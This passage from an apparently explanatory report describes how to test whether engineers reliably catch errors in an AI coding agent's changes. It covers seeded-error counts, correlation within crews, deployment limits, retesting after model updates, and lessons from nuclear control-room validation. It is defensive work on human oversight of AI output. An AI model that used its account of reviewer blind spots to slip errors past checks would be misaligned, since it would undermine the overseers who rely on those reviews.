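| Controls operated correctly | 60% | 28% | 84% and 82% |

Students and former operators both found watching the gauges the hardest task. With touchscreens, the former operators missed at least as many changes as the students did, but were about three times as likely to operate a control correctly. The former operators used full control panels, while the students used simplified ones. A plant that used the students' results to predict operators' performance would have been roughly right about the gauges but badly wrong about the controls, so no single correction would turn student error rates into operator error rates.

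Students and former operators agreed better on workload. On the touchscreen simulator, *Novices as Models of Expert Operators* found no significant difference between them in overall workload or any of its six components. With only 18 former operators, this is weak evidence that the two groups' workload was the same. On a second questionnaire, the former operators reported significantly lower demands of three kinds, including judging the timing of events.

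Workload ratings also varied with the simulator. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 2* (Hughes, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2023), 30 former operators worked in pairs on a full-scope simulator with conventional panels. Their ratings of overall workload, mental demand, effort and frustration followed a different pattern from those of the 18 who used touchscreens. Testing with experts is therefore not enough if the test setting differs from the real one.

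These studies also left out the tasks that matter most for vetting. The researchers chose tasks that required only following rules or using simple skills, because students lacked the knowledge for anything else. Judging whether a plausible diagnosis is wrong usually takes the knowledge those students lacked.

Students can reasonably stand in for experts when researchers are comparing designs on a task that students can learn fully. Tests with students can show that one display makes a warning easier to notice, or that a list of required readings reduces skipped checks, but not how often an experienced engineer or operator will catch a subtle error. Idaho National Laboratory recommends testing throughout the design process instead of only at the end. An organization could use students for the early comparisons and save its real reviewers for the final test. That test should include reviewers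 who are tired, new or overworked if such people will do the job.

### What to record

The test should be judged by what reviewers decide, because their impressions of how well they did can be wrong. In the first Hughes and colleagues report, students using touchscreens rated their own performance higher than students using a mouse did, but they missed more gauge changes and operated fewer controls correctly.

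For each case, the shop should record whether the engineer accepted the change, rejected it or asked for another check. A request for another check counts as a catch only if that check exposes the error. The shop should also ask for the engineer's reason, because an engineer who rejects a dangerous change over its untidy formatting has not noticed the danger. It should ask for the reason after the decision, since questions during the task can direct people to evidence they would have missed.

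A log of which files and lines each engineer opened, and for how long, helps explain the misses. Engineers who never opened the edited test need a different remedy from those who opened it but didn't notice the change.

### How many seeded errors are enough

Suppose reviewers catch all 30 seeded errors in a test. If their true miss rate were *p*, and the results were independent, the chance of catching every one of *n* errors would be

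(1 − p)ⁿ

If a reviewer misses 10 percent of errors, the chance of catching all 30 in a test is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. If the reviewer misses 5 percent, the chance is 21 percent. A perfect score would therefore be surprising at a miss rate of 10 percent or more, but not at 5 percent. To rule out a given miss rate with 95 percent confidence, the test needs enough errors that a reviewer with that rate would have only a 5 percent chance of catching them all.

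| Miss rate to rule out | Errors needed if reviewers miss none | Errors needed if they miss one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |

Which row the shop needs depends on how many bad changes it can accept. Its engineers review about 150,000 changes a year, of which 150 are wrong. At a miss rate of 10 percent, 15 of those would go live, compared with one or two at 1 percent. If 15 is too many, a perfect score on a test with 30 errors isn't enough.

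The calculation assumes that the results are independent. Suppose five crews face six seeded errors each and catch all 30. If one crew in five always misses such errors and the rest never do, the true miss rate is 20 percent. Five crews chosen at random would still all be good ones, and get a perfect score, 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). With 30 independent results and the same miss rate, the chance of a perfect score would be about 1 in 800.

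The usual correction for repeated trials is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here *m* is the number of errors each crew faces and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between results from the same crew. With six errors per crew and a correlation of 0.5, the 30 results are equivalent to about 8.6 independent ones, and a perfect score rules out only miss rates above about 30 percent. If each crew's results always agreed, there would effectively be only five results, and the limit would rise to 45 percent. This dependence within crews supports O'Hara and colleagues' practice of counting sample size in crews.

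The same problem arises if 30 engineers all catch the same seeded error. This shows that engineers catch that error, but not that they catch others. A good test needs many people and many different errors.

The shop has only 30 engineers, so it can get at most 30 first encounters with a seeded error, which is too few to show a miss rate below 1 percent. It could pool results with companies that use the same agent and a similar review process, or add automatic protection so it can tolerate a higher miss rate. For instance, a rule in a separate system that blocks unscreened payments may be easier to test 299 times than an engineer.

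### What result stops deployment

The shop should write down its limits before the test. It might require engineers to catch all 30 seeded errors and reject no more than 3 of the 30 harmless changes that look similar. An engineer who rejects everything would fail the second limit. That limit can be looser because needless rejections usually do less harm than missed errors. Rejecting three of the 30 harmless changes is consistent with a true rate of needless rejection as high as 24 percent.

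A strict limit will also rule out some good arrangements. Engineers who miss only 1 percent of errors would still miss at least one error in a test of 30 about a quarter of the time. The shop can reduce this risk by using a larger test that allows one miss, but it has to choose that test before it sees the results.

After a failed test, the shop should keep the agent's changes off the live system, or limit it to changes that are easy to reverse, until it has found and fixed the cause. Repeating the test without changing anything would eventually produce a pass by luck. Reviewers who miss 10 percent of errors have about a 4 percent chance of catching all 30 errors in one test, but a 19 percent chance of at least one perfect score in five attempts. A retest should therefore follow a specific change, use new errors, and include engineers who have not seen the old ones. The shop should also report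 every attempt.

A test of the review arrangement should also compare the reviewed output with the agent's output alone, because a team can pass a test on seeded errors and still make the final result worse, as the physicians in the skin study did.

### Where a good result can mislead

People behave differently when they know someone is testing them. O'Hara and colleagues point out that simulator crews expect something to go wrong and face no real conflict between safety and keeping the plant running. This probably makes them more careful than they would be at work.

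Testing during ordinary work removes much of the problem, since the engineer has the usual deadlines and doesn't know which change is the test. If the shop has to use a separate session, the shop can add long uneventful periods and a queue of customers waiting for the repair. It can also compare how long engineers spend on a change in the test and at work. If they take four minutes in the test and 40 seconds at work, the result is weak evidence of how well they normally review changes.

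Seeded errors may also be easier to catch than real ones, because a tester may invent errors that are more obvious than an AI system's mistakes. This perhaps happened with the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. The shop can seed mistakes the agent has really made, especially those that engineers approved at the time, but these won't include errors nobody has noticed yet. To look for those, specialists could examine a random sample of approved changes in much more depth than an ordinary review allows. If they found no errors in 299 changes, the shop could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of approved changes contained an error the specialists would recognize.

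The result may no longer hold when the model is updated. The new version may make different mistakes or present the same ones more persuasively, so reviewers can miss a larger share of its mistakes even if it makes fewer. The NRC faces a similar problem when plants modify their control rooms. Its guidance calls for review of a new validation if a modification may change people's tasks, make them more demanding, or degrade performance through its effects on displays and procedures, though a minor change may not need one.

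A shop could apply the same rule to its agent. Before adopting a new version, it could run both versions on the same stored problems and compare their mistakes and explanations. If these look similar, a small retest may be enough. If the new version makes a new kind of mistake, engineers need to review seeded examples of it before the shop relies on their review to catch it. Until then, the shop can keep using the old version for payments and security.

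If the reviewer's role changes, the arrangement needs a full retest, even if the model stays the same. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues studied automation that waits for a person's consent and automation that goes ahead unless the person objects. The second kind did not consistently reduce workload and in some scenarios increased it, particularly on simpler tasks. If the shop lets its agent act unless an engineer objects within a minute, the earlier test no longer applies, because an engineer who is busy with something else would approve the change by doing nothing.
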